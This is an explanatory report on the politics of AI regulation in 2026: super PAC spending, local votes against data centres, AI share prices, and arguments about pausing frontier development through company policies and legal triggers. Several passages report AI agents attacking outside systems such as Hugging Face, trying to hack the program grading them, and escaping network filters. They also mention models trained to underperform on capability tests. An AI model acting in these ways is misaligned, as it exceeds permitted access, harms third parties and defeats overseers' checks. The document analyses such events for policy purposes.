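Two networks of super PACs fought over AI policy in the 2026 midterm elections. A super PAC is a US political fund that may spend without limit on elections but may not give money to candidates. Leading the Future wanted light regulation and a single set of national rules. Its biggest donors included the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among its biggest donors. Public First wanted stronger safeguards and had significant backing from Anthropic.

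*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to Public First. The company gave millions more to a nonprofit linked to that network, on condition that none of it be spent on elections. Anthropic may have acted out of conviction, a belief that strict rules would hurt it less than its rivals, or both. Whatever its motive, legislators who wanted stronger rules had an ally with money, as opponents of CFCs did once DuPont changed sides.

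Published totals for AI spending range from $28 million to "hundreds of millions" because they count different things:

- **$250 million** is the total for AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together, according to White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*. Crypto accounts for $170 million, which leaves about $80 million for AI.
- **$79 million** is what AI super PACs on both sides spent across 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. It comes from White's own tracker and so matches the figure above.
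- **$55.5 million** is the same tracker's figure for mid-August, when the groups had raised $107 million, as Chenoweth (2026), in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*, reports.
- **$50.7 million** is what the two main networks spent in the primaries, by Sledge's count.
- **$29 million** is direct spending by groups that favour the industry, up to late October. Rouhandeh warns that it leaves out nonprofits that need not name their donors.
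- **$28.4 million** is Leading the Future's spending alone up to mid-October, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*.

CNBC's July report of "hundreds of millions" covered the whole sector. Groups that wanted light regulation spent less than half of the $79 million, by the narrower counts.

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million and ended the campaign with just over $20 million. Its known spending on federal candidates explains only part of the difference. Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after OpenAI staff protested. The network also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes Sledge's analysis. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

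### The Alex Bores primary

Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who co-wrote the RAISE Act, ran for Congress in a Manhattan district. Before the Democratic primary in June, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge puts the two networks' combined total slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher.

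This looks like the kind of warning to legislators that Stigler described. But the side supporting Bores spent nearly twice as much as the side attacking him, so the result does not show that the industry's money was decisive. Leading the Future also gained little from his defeat, because Lasher had campaigned on AI safety too and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Bores said the spending had raised the profile of AI as an issue.

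The threat of spending can still influence legislators who never become targets. White argues that such funds get much of their power from lawmakers' fear of them. That effect doesn't appear in election results, and nobody has measured it for AI.

### The general election

After the primaries, Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. According to Sledge, only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Sledge thinks the groups had noticed how unpopular AI had become.

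Among close races, they spent the most on South Carolina's Senate race, where two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million to support the Republican, Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Most Republicans backed by either AI network in the closest races lost.

A fund can report a high success rate by supporting candidates who were going to win anyway. White shows that candidates backed by the crypto industry's main fund won all 74 races in which they were the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. The success rates of groups that favour AI regulation should be read with the same caution, since a Democratic landslide helped many of their candidates.

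Democrats won both houses of Congress in 2026. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, published the day after the vote, Hashim (2026) expected them to hold up to 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats. He did not think AI had decided votes outside some local contests. The result is therefore weak evidence that voters punished politicians for supporting AI, although it may have a large effect on AI policy.

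### Voters reject data centres

Local votes on data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI, give clearer evidence about AI itself. On 3 November, voters in ten states sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local measures, according to The Next Web's *US voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures* (2026). Of the 41 measures, 21 were in Ohio. In the Ohio city of Piqua, where Meta plans a $1 billion data centre, residents removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had supported it. Edgewater, Florida, added a ban to its city charter. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects.

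Other counts are lower. Hashim wrote that "over 30" restrictions had passed, and Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, counted towns rather than restrictions. Both wrote the day after the vote, when some results may have been missing. Some measures may also have asked voters to approve a project, in which case opponents would have won by defeating the measure, without passing a restriction.

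The 40-out-of-41 result is not representative of American towns, because a measure usually reaches the ballot only where opponents have already organised. But an NBC exit poll found that 76 per cent of voters would oppose a new data centre in their community, so opposition extends well beyond those places.

Mahoney reports that voters complained mainly about electricity bills and pollution. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, adds that they wanted local control. The shale boom won over districts where it paid landowners royalties. A data centre employs few people once it is running and sends most of its profits elsewhere, while using the same power grid and water supply as its neighbours. A booming industry seems to win political support where local people earn money from it, but it can create opponents if it mainly raises their costs.

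Public revenue did not protect data centres either. Cigarettes brought in revenue, but Texas had exempted data centres from sales tax. The projected cost of the exemption approached $3.3 billion, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). An organiser in El Paso told Ruddock that rural voters had noticed the state giving away billions while their schools closed.

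Gina Hinojosa, who unseated Governor Greg Abbott in Texas, campaigned for a data-centre moratorium until the state passed laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. Abbott had already ordered a halt to permits in September. Goldman Sachs estimated that states likely to restrict data centres held about 45 per cent of planned US capacity.

These restrictions could slow the industry down, but they don't regulate what a model may do or whether a company must test it. They also apply mostly to data centres that haven't been built yet, so no local jobs depend on them. A town that already had a large data centre might vote differently.

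### Polls, seats and laws

Polls show that the public is worried about AI. In September 2026, 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity", according to Hashim and colleagues. In exit polls, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Yet in a *New York Times*/Siena poll, fewer than 0.5 per cent named either as the most important issue in their vote.

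Question wording explains much of this gap. A voter can call ten issues major factors but name only one as the most important, and people are more likely to mention AI when the pollster has mentioned it first. Despite the low figure, AI and technology ranked sixth among topics in Democrats' campaign advertising, ahead of crime, which suggests that candidates expected the subject to win votes.

Winning seats is a further step, but the new members had not voted on anything by December. Many of the local measures do have legal force, though they may not last because states can overrule their cities, as Texas did with Denton's fracking ban.

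Federal political will to regulate AI remained weak. The public favored regulation long before November 2026, but Congress still had not enacted a statute. The Kids Online Safety Act similarly had public support but had not become law.

### The fall in AI shares

Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the midterms. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) interprets the fall as investors preparing for a Democratic Congress. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) point to fears of slower data centre construction. Investors also had doubts about financing and whether AI spending would pay off, so politics was probably only part of the cause.

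If investors sold because of the election, they believed that voters could impose real costs on a very large industry. They would have had less reason to sell if they thought the economy depended too much on AI for it to be restricted. But share prices only reflect investors' forecasts, which could be wrong.

A falling market also makes the cost of restricting AI more visible, because millions of Americans hold shares in AI companies through pension funds and retirement accounts. If the economy slows in 2027, opponents of regulation can repeat Sacks's warning about a recession, whether or not regulation caused the slowdown, much as coal counties blamed environmental rules for their decline. Callander lists money and message among four sources of industry power, and a falling market reduces the industry's money but may make its message more persuasive.

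Which effect is stronger will depend on what the new Congress does while prices are low. A strict law passed during a downturn would be much better evidence against the claim than one passed during a boom, because legislators would have passed it when the losses were easiest to see.

### Federal and EU action in December 2026

At the start of December the United States had no federal statute on the safety of frontier models. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency to test models and also to regulate competition and data, much as Callander recommends. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind made a more modest proposal, to copy the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Altman and Elon Musk praised his proposal, but Ramzanali and Lenhart point out that this body works only because a government agency supervises it and decades of federal law support it.

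Hashim expects Congress to pass a bill in early 2027 requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models. With 56 senators, Democrats would need four Republicans to end a filibuster. Overriding a veto by Trump would take 67 votes in the Senate and two-thirds of the House. Hashim thinks Trump might sign the bill, partly because AI companies are softening their opposition. Irwin and colleagues expect new Democratic members to divide over AI, which would be another obstacle.

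States have continued to act first. In November, California officials proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI laboratories. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October over alleged harm to children from ChatGPT, modeling the suit on New Mexico's case against Meta, according to Hashim and Irwin.

The EU has strong legal powers that it has barely used. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after their agents had broken into outside systems. Imposing a large fine or banning a popular model would test European political will much more than passing the AI Act did.

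### Answers to the five questions

1. **Size at the first warning.** In May 2023 hundreds of AI scientists and executives signed a public statement that AI might cause human extinction. AI developers had little revenue at the time, though Microsoft and Google, which stood behind some of them, were already among the world's largest companies. Leaded gasoline also began as a small product with very large owners.
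2. **Time to a binding rule.** The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply after 27 months, and California passed SB 53 a month later. That is fast by the standards of tobacco or fossil fuels. Congress has taken more than three and a half years without passing a comparable law.
3. **Who resisted.** Investors, some of the companies and the White House did. Unions opposed preemption, and AI's many users have so far played a much smaller part than Uber's riders did.
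4. **Substitutes.** The state laws let customers keep the same models, much as the first car safety standards left people with cars. If a government blocked a new model, customers could go on using the previous one, but a company that had spent billions on the new one would have nothing to sell in its place.
5. **What broke the resistance.** Divisions among AI companies and the break-ins weakened it, and higher electricity bills turned many voters against data centres. In Congress, resistance has not yet broken.

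## Staged AI development and the problem of stopping later

AI companies build and release their models in steps, and each step gives governments another chance to stop development. Each step also adds customers and investors, who could make a later stop harder, and evidence of harm, which could make it easier. Events in 2026 suggest that the public loses little from a pause on new models while existing models stay available. A pause would lose most of this advantage if a government waited until AI could do the work of AI researchers, because the government would then have to restrict models already in use.

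### Gradual release and pausing at human level

OpenAI releases more capable systems gradually, an approach it calls iterative deployment. In a 2023 essay, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Sam Altman argued that this gives people and institutions time to see what AI can do, adapt the economy and write rules. The company can also learn from its mistakes while they are still small. For example, IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI designed new safety tests around failures it had seen in real use.

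Altman did not assume that gradual release would always be enough. In the same essay, he wrote that leading developers might one day have to agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power used to create new models. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked outside companies, including the AI model host Hugging Face, while trying to score higher on a security test. Altman then said that developers might have to "pace" AI to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

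Another plan is to advance AI to about human level, use the resulting systems for safety research, and only then pause. Its supporters think that AI will not be catastrophically dangerous before that point and that human-level systems would greatly help make later ones safe. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, holds a related view. In *How to pace the US frontier*, its members say they are confident that aggressive slowing would be right once companies would rather dismiss all their human software engineers than give up AI. Their median estimates for when this will happen range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether to start slowing aggressively today.

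In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. He compares studying these problems in those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By September 2026, however, he believed that an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk.

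Governments would need the political will to make many small corrections under gradual release, but to pause at human level they would need the will to make one very large decision when the technology has just become most valuable.

### Why a later pause could be harder

People who want a pause soon have criticised the plan to wait, mainly because of the money involved. AI that could do most human work would be worth far more than today's models, so companies and their lobbyists would fight harder to keep developing it. Company leaders would also weigh a certain loss from stopping against an uncertain disaster from continuing, which would tempt them to judge the risk low.

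The critics add that any AI able to speed up safety research could also speed up research that makes AI more capable, and would probably help that research more because its progress is easier to measure. Work that once took a team of PhDs might then take one person with access to the latest model, and a government would struggle to find that person.

The argument about money assumes that a technology's value gives its makers power to block rules. Earlier cases only partly support this, since Congress passed the car safety law when General Motors was richer than any company before it. Later car rules were much harder to impose because they threatened to stop production. The value of human-level AI therefore matters most if a pause would take that value away.

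In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) lists 15 developments that could make governments lose the ability to restrain AI, and rates how hard each would be to reverse. He rates society's dependence on AI as difficult to reverse, but the influence of AI companies as reversible. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction.

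These ratings are judgements, but they are plausible. A scandal or an election can reduce a company's influence within months, but a hospital that has reorganised its work around AI can't quickly go back. Barnett also thinks that dependence and company influence make each other worse. If so, company influence may be harder to reverse than he rated it while the dependence lasts.

Barnett worries more about technical developments than about politics. He rates five developments as almost impossible to reverse, all of them technical: progress in algorithms, the arrival of new, more efficient ways to build AI, the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, its release, and the release of models that can run and spread without human help.

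His argument depends on a plan for stopping in which governments would ban training runs above a set amount of computing power, move AI chips into monitored data centres and check one another's compliance. This could work today because training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which are hard to hide. But better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, according to the estimates Barnett cites. A model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 370 in three years at the lowest rate, or about three in two years at the highest.

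The window could therefore close even if political will did not weaken. Barnett's case is thus partly independent of the claim about commercial success, although commercial success pays for much of the research that improves the algorithms.

### Why a later pause could be easier

Supporters of a conditional pause would stop development only when tests showed that a system had become dangerous. They expect people to become more willing to pause as models improve, because the evidence of danger will be clearer. They also think a conditional pause would attract wider support, because it would not require anyone to give up something they already do, and most people can accept that nobody should build a system known to be very dangerous.

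The Hugging Face attack is the best example so far of evidence changing minds. According to Amodei, a large group of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the program grading them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group, just as badly behaved, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement that July, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if that became necessary.

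The people closest to the technology reacted much more strongly than governments did. On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Judged by binding rules, the attack had produced no new federal political will by December.

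Job losses could do more to build support for regulation. Some advocates of an early pause concede that the public already dislikes AI, and that mass unemployment might create enough political will to outweigh the money. They hope so, but do not want to rely on it. There was little sign of mass unemployment by June 2026, when the American rate was still 4.3 per cent, as the Internet Governance Project (2026) pointed out in a sceptical reply to calls for a pause. Workers who lose their jobs to AI may also not all blame AI, just as coal mining communities blamed environmental rules for jobs that cheap gas had destroyed.

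Institutions can also gain practice over time. CPO Magazine reports that the Illinois law gives developers 72 hours to report critical safety failures and requires an annual outside audit. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* organizes the company's internal risk reviews around Californian and European law. A company that has paid for such a system has less reason to fight the rule it was built to meet, as Coate and Morris's model of policy persistence would predict.

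This is a good argument for regulating early, but not for staged release by itself, because officials don't learn how to stop a training run by watching companies finish one. The AI Futures Project similarly recommends trying moderate limits now, to set a precedent and to teach regulators how to apply stricter ones.

### Existing models and the next one

A pause on development restricts models that nobody outside the companies has used yet, not the ones people already depend on. Barnett's plan would let people keep running existing models because this makes a pause less damaging economically and easier politically. Similarly, the AI Futures Project's simplest proposal would require companies to use all their computing power to serve outside customers, leaving none for training. The companies would keep earning money, and their data centres would stay busy.

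A milder version would reserve 70 per cent of computing power for customers and 25 per cent for safety research that companies must publish, leaving 5 per cent for improving models. The publication requirement would remove most of the temptation to label other research as safety work, because competitors could copy the results.

Several earlier rules, such as Britain's tobacco ban and Australia's age limit, succeeded partly because they spared existing adult users. A pause on new AI models would spare even more people, so it should meet less resistance from users than Uber's opponents did.

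Investors are in a different position, because they have paid for progress that has not happened yet. A simple formula shows how much this can matter. If a company's profits grow at a steady rate for ever, its value is

value = next year's profit ÷ (discount rate − growth rate)

Suppose a company expects a profit of $10 billion next year and investors discount future profits at 10 per cent a year. If they expect profits to grow by 8 per cent a year, the company is worth $500 billion. If a pause cuts expected growth to 4 per cent, it is worth $167 billion. Its owners' shares have lost two-thirds of their value, even though the company has lost no customers.

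Anthropic's finances show the same problem at a real company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's filing for its share listing as a plan to have AI build better AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. The company had promised to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, more than 24 years of revenue at the rate of the first half of 2026. The promise makes sense only if sales keep growing very fast. However, Anthropic had $131 billion in hand, and its reported loss of about $80 billion came from revaluing notes as its shares rose.

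Investors did not object to a small delay. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and that it had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Its shares rose about 8 per cent to $98.85 in early trading, according to a Reuters report cited in Parekh (2026), *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. One morning's trading is weak evidence, especially since the price had fallen below the $83 listing price the week before. Investors may also have liked the prospect of a law that would slow Anthropic's rivals. A pause of a year or more, with no fixed end, would test their tolerance much more.

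The distinction between existing and future models also stops being useful if an existing model is dangerous. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help to develop a dangerous successor. Human-level AI would probably qualify. A government that paused development at that point could not simply let everyone keep using the model, because they might use it to build the next one. Officials would have to monitor its use, even on small groups of chips, since a model that took tens of thousands of chips to train can run on a few.

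Deleting the model would not solve the problem either, because no government could prove to another that it had destroyed every copy. An early pause takes little from users, but by human level they might have come to rely on what a pause would take away. This is a better argument for stopping early than the one about money.

### What companies did when their own limits applied

Leading AI companies have written safety policies that require certain precautions once their models reach certain capabilities. These policies act as private advance triggers, which are rules set beforehand that take effect when a specified condition is met. Companies began to loosen the rules before the limits had constrained anyone for long.

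OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets levels of dangerous capability that require safeguards. Since 2025 it has allowed OpenAI to relax those safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI must announce the change and keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's. Anthropic's first safety policy, in 2023, committed it to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models. In February 2026 the company dropped the promise to pause alone, arguing that if it did, less careful developers would set the pace. Fear of competitors explains these changes better than customers' dependence on the products does.

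OpenAI nevertheless paused twice in 2026. After the Hugging Face attack, it also found early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking ability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold at publication on 18 August. New monitoring systems used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work they monitored, and the company acknowledged "great cost and delays" to its research.

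Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026) reports that the improvements were not enough. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run. It then paused all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

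That pause ended on 1 October. The Beijing business newspaper 北京商报 reports in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that ChatGPT and OpenAI's service for outside developers worked normally throughout. It adds that monitors raised the alarm within 15 minutes and that OpenAI decided to abandon the affected run and start a new one. Anthropic, which was dealing with its own break-ins, moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability and paused some training it considered non-essential.

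These pauses show that a leading company can stop its most advanced work without cutting off its customers. But both were short, and each followed a security failure that engineers knew how to repair. Neither showed whether OpenAI would stop for a danger with no known remedy while a competitor moved ahead. No outsider could have forced the company to stop or to stay stopped. The makers of leaded gasoline also halted sales voluntarily in 1925, then resumed them and continued selling for half a century.

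On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its share listing that it had met a threshold in its safety policy for AI that speeds up AI research. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on observations of current ones. An early warning should work this way, coming before the harm. But meeting the threshold did not stop Anthropic from developing new models. Its 14-day wait and six-week delay came three weeks later.

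Those steps went slightly further than the share filing, in which Mowshowitz had found no promise to slow down alone. But Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long as the one Anthropic adopted. The gap roughly shows how much more restraint the company will accept if its rivals have to accept it too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI altogether "both infeasible and undesirable" and wants to slow it down instead.

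Critics doubt that companies should make this choice at all. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reports that in June Anthropic first proposed a verifiable way to pause, in case AI began improving itself faster than society could manage. Days earlier, the company had filed confidentially to sell shares. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* describes suspicions that such warnings are a business strategy. In the same article, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa put the chance of a slowdown at zero, partly because he thought Elon Musk would never agree to one. By September Musk had responded favourably to Amodei's proposal and OpenAI had paused, so his prediction was too strong.

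Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei may be sincere but objects that his company, Anthropic, is winning the race he wants to slow. Anthropic was preparing to tell investors about a possible $30 trillion market. Mowshowitz (2026), who wants much stricter limits, makes a related criticism in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that a company that races to set a good example also pushes its competitors to race.

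### AI compared with the earlier technologies

The table compares frontier AI with the earlier cases. Reversibility here means how far a late rule can undo the harm.

| Technology | Speed of spread | Substitute | Visibility of harm | Division within industry | Rivalry between states | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded gasoline | Most US fuel within about 15 years | Ethanol and benzene blends; later, unleaded fuel | Factory deaths obvious; slow poisoning hidden | United in 1925; car makers broke away by 1970 | Minor | Blood lead falls quickly; damage to children lasts |
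| Tobacco | Mass market long before 1950 | None good for decades | Slow and statistical | United until Philip Morris backed the 2009 law | Minor | Quitting lowers the risk |
| Cars | Mass market long before 1965 | A safer car | Immediate: nearly 50,000 US deaths a year | Mostly united; insurers on the other side | Minor for safety rules | High, as old cars wear out |
| CFCs | About 45 years before the first warning | Easy for spray cans, costly for cooling | Invisible until the ozone hole | DuPont changed sides in 1986 | US against Europe, until a treaty | Slow: ozone recovers by about 2066 |
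| Fossil fuels | More than a century | Few at a similar price until the 2010s | Slow and diffuse | Some large companies wanted limits | Strong | Low: carbon dioxide lasts for centuries |
| Social media | A billion Facebook users in eight years | The same apps with safer settings | Disputed | Divided over child safety bills | Minor, except over TikTok | High for design; less so for harm already done |
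| Frontier AI | 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in three years | Existing models, if they are safe | Break-ins visible; the worst feared harms have not happened | Openly divided | Very strong | High for an online service; almost none for a model anyone can download |

AI shares two of the features that helped governments act on CFCs. The industry is divided, and most customers could manage with what they already have. But in international rivalry, AI most resembles fossil fuels, where American senators refused to accept limits that did not also bind China and India.

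That rivalry limits how long any American pause could last. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months, and that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. Catching up would take longer than the current lead because Chinese developers learn from American models, so an American pause would slow them too. A pause under an international agreement could last much longer. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust, though he thinks today's leaders are unlikely to accept the same for AI.

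A late rule might also achieve less for AI than for the other technologies. Car makers can fit airbags to next year's cars, and Meta can change its apps overnight. But the largest downloadable AI models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and no government can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it.

### Advance triggers in law

Congress could pass a law now that would automatically pause AI development if specified dangers appeared later. Opponents of the pause would then have to win a vote to repeal it, and they would need two-thirds of both houses if the president vetoed the repeal. Without such a law, supporters of a pause would have to pass one after a danger appeared, and 41 senators could block it.

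A trigger also lets investors plan for a pause. A bank that knows a law may halt the training of new models will lend less for data centres that would only be profitable if training continues. The industry would then have less wasted investment to complain about when the pause came. This reverses the process in Coate and Morris's model.

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) expects governments to try to slow AI at some point, whether or not they are ready, and warns that if they are unprepared, they will hurriedly adopt a flawed mechanism. He thinks the problem is that nobody knows what slowing AI would mean in practice, so opponents accuse supporters of wanting things they don't, and supporters claim benefits that might never appear.

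The hardest part of writing a trigger is choosing the condition.

- **Computing power** is easy to measure, but a fixed number soon goes out of date. California's SB 53 applies to models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most Claude models released that year had taken fewer, including some that advanced the frontier.
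- **Capability** is closer to what matters. The Decoder reports that Anthropic itself proposes moving from computing power to capability over time, and reviewing the criteria at least once a year. But a company could train a model to do badly on the test. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could usually detect this, while Barnett doubts that anyone yet knows which capability marks the point of no return.
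- **Estimated risk** is closer still, but it depends on judgement. The AI Futures Project gives the example of limiting each company to a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe a month. With three companies, and treating each month's risk as independent, that adds up to about 42 per cent over 18 months and 60 per cent over 30. A monthly limit would therefore need a limit on the total as well.
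- **Time** is the simplest condition. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would apply to every new frontier model, so nobody would have to prove that it was dangerous first. But it would only delay a dangerous model unless officials could also extend the wait.

A later legislature can override or repeal any trigger that an earlier one adopted. In 1997 Congress adopted a formula that would cut doctors' pay under Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, whenever spending grew too fast. Congress overrode the cuts 17 times between 2003 and 2014 and abolished the formula in 2015. The doctors were a concentrated interest, and each cut would have caused them an immediate, visible loss.

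Officials can also block a rule without repealing it. They can postpone it, as Congress and the EPA did with the 1970 car emission limits, or decline to enforce it, as President Trump did with the TikTok law. An official who opposed a pause on AI could refuse to declare that a model had met the condition for one, and Congress could cut the budget of the agency that ran the tests.

Some of these escapes are easier to close than others. A law could require an independent body to announce the test results and let outsiders sue if the government did nothing. Environmental groups used such lawsuits to force decisions on leaded gasoline and CFCs. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed, and Mowshowitz agrees. State rules would then survive if Congress repealed the federal trigger, although a state could not easily stop a company from training a model elsewhere.

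A trigger is also more likely to survive if few people lose much when it takes effect. The timetable for CFCs became stricter after 1987 because substitutes arrived sooner and cost less than expected. For AI, this favours a trigger that applies before a model goes on sale and before it is dangerous enough that officials would also have to restrict its use.
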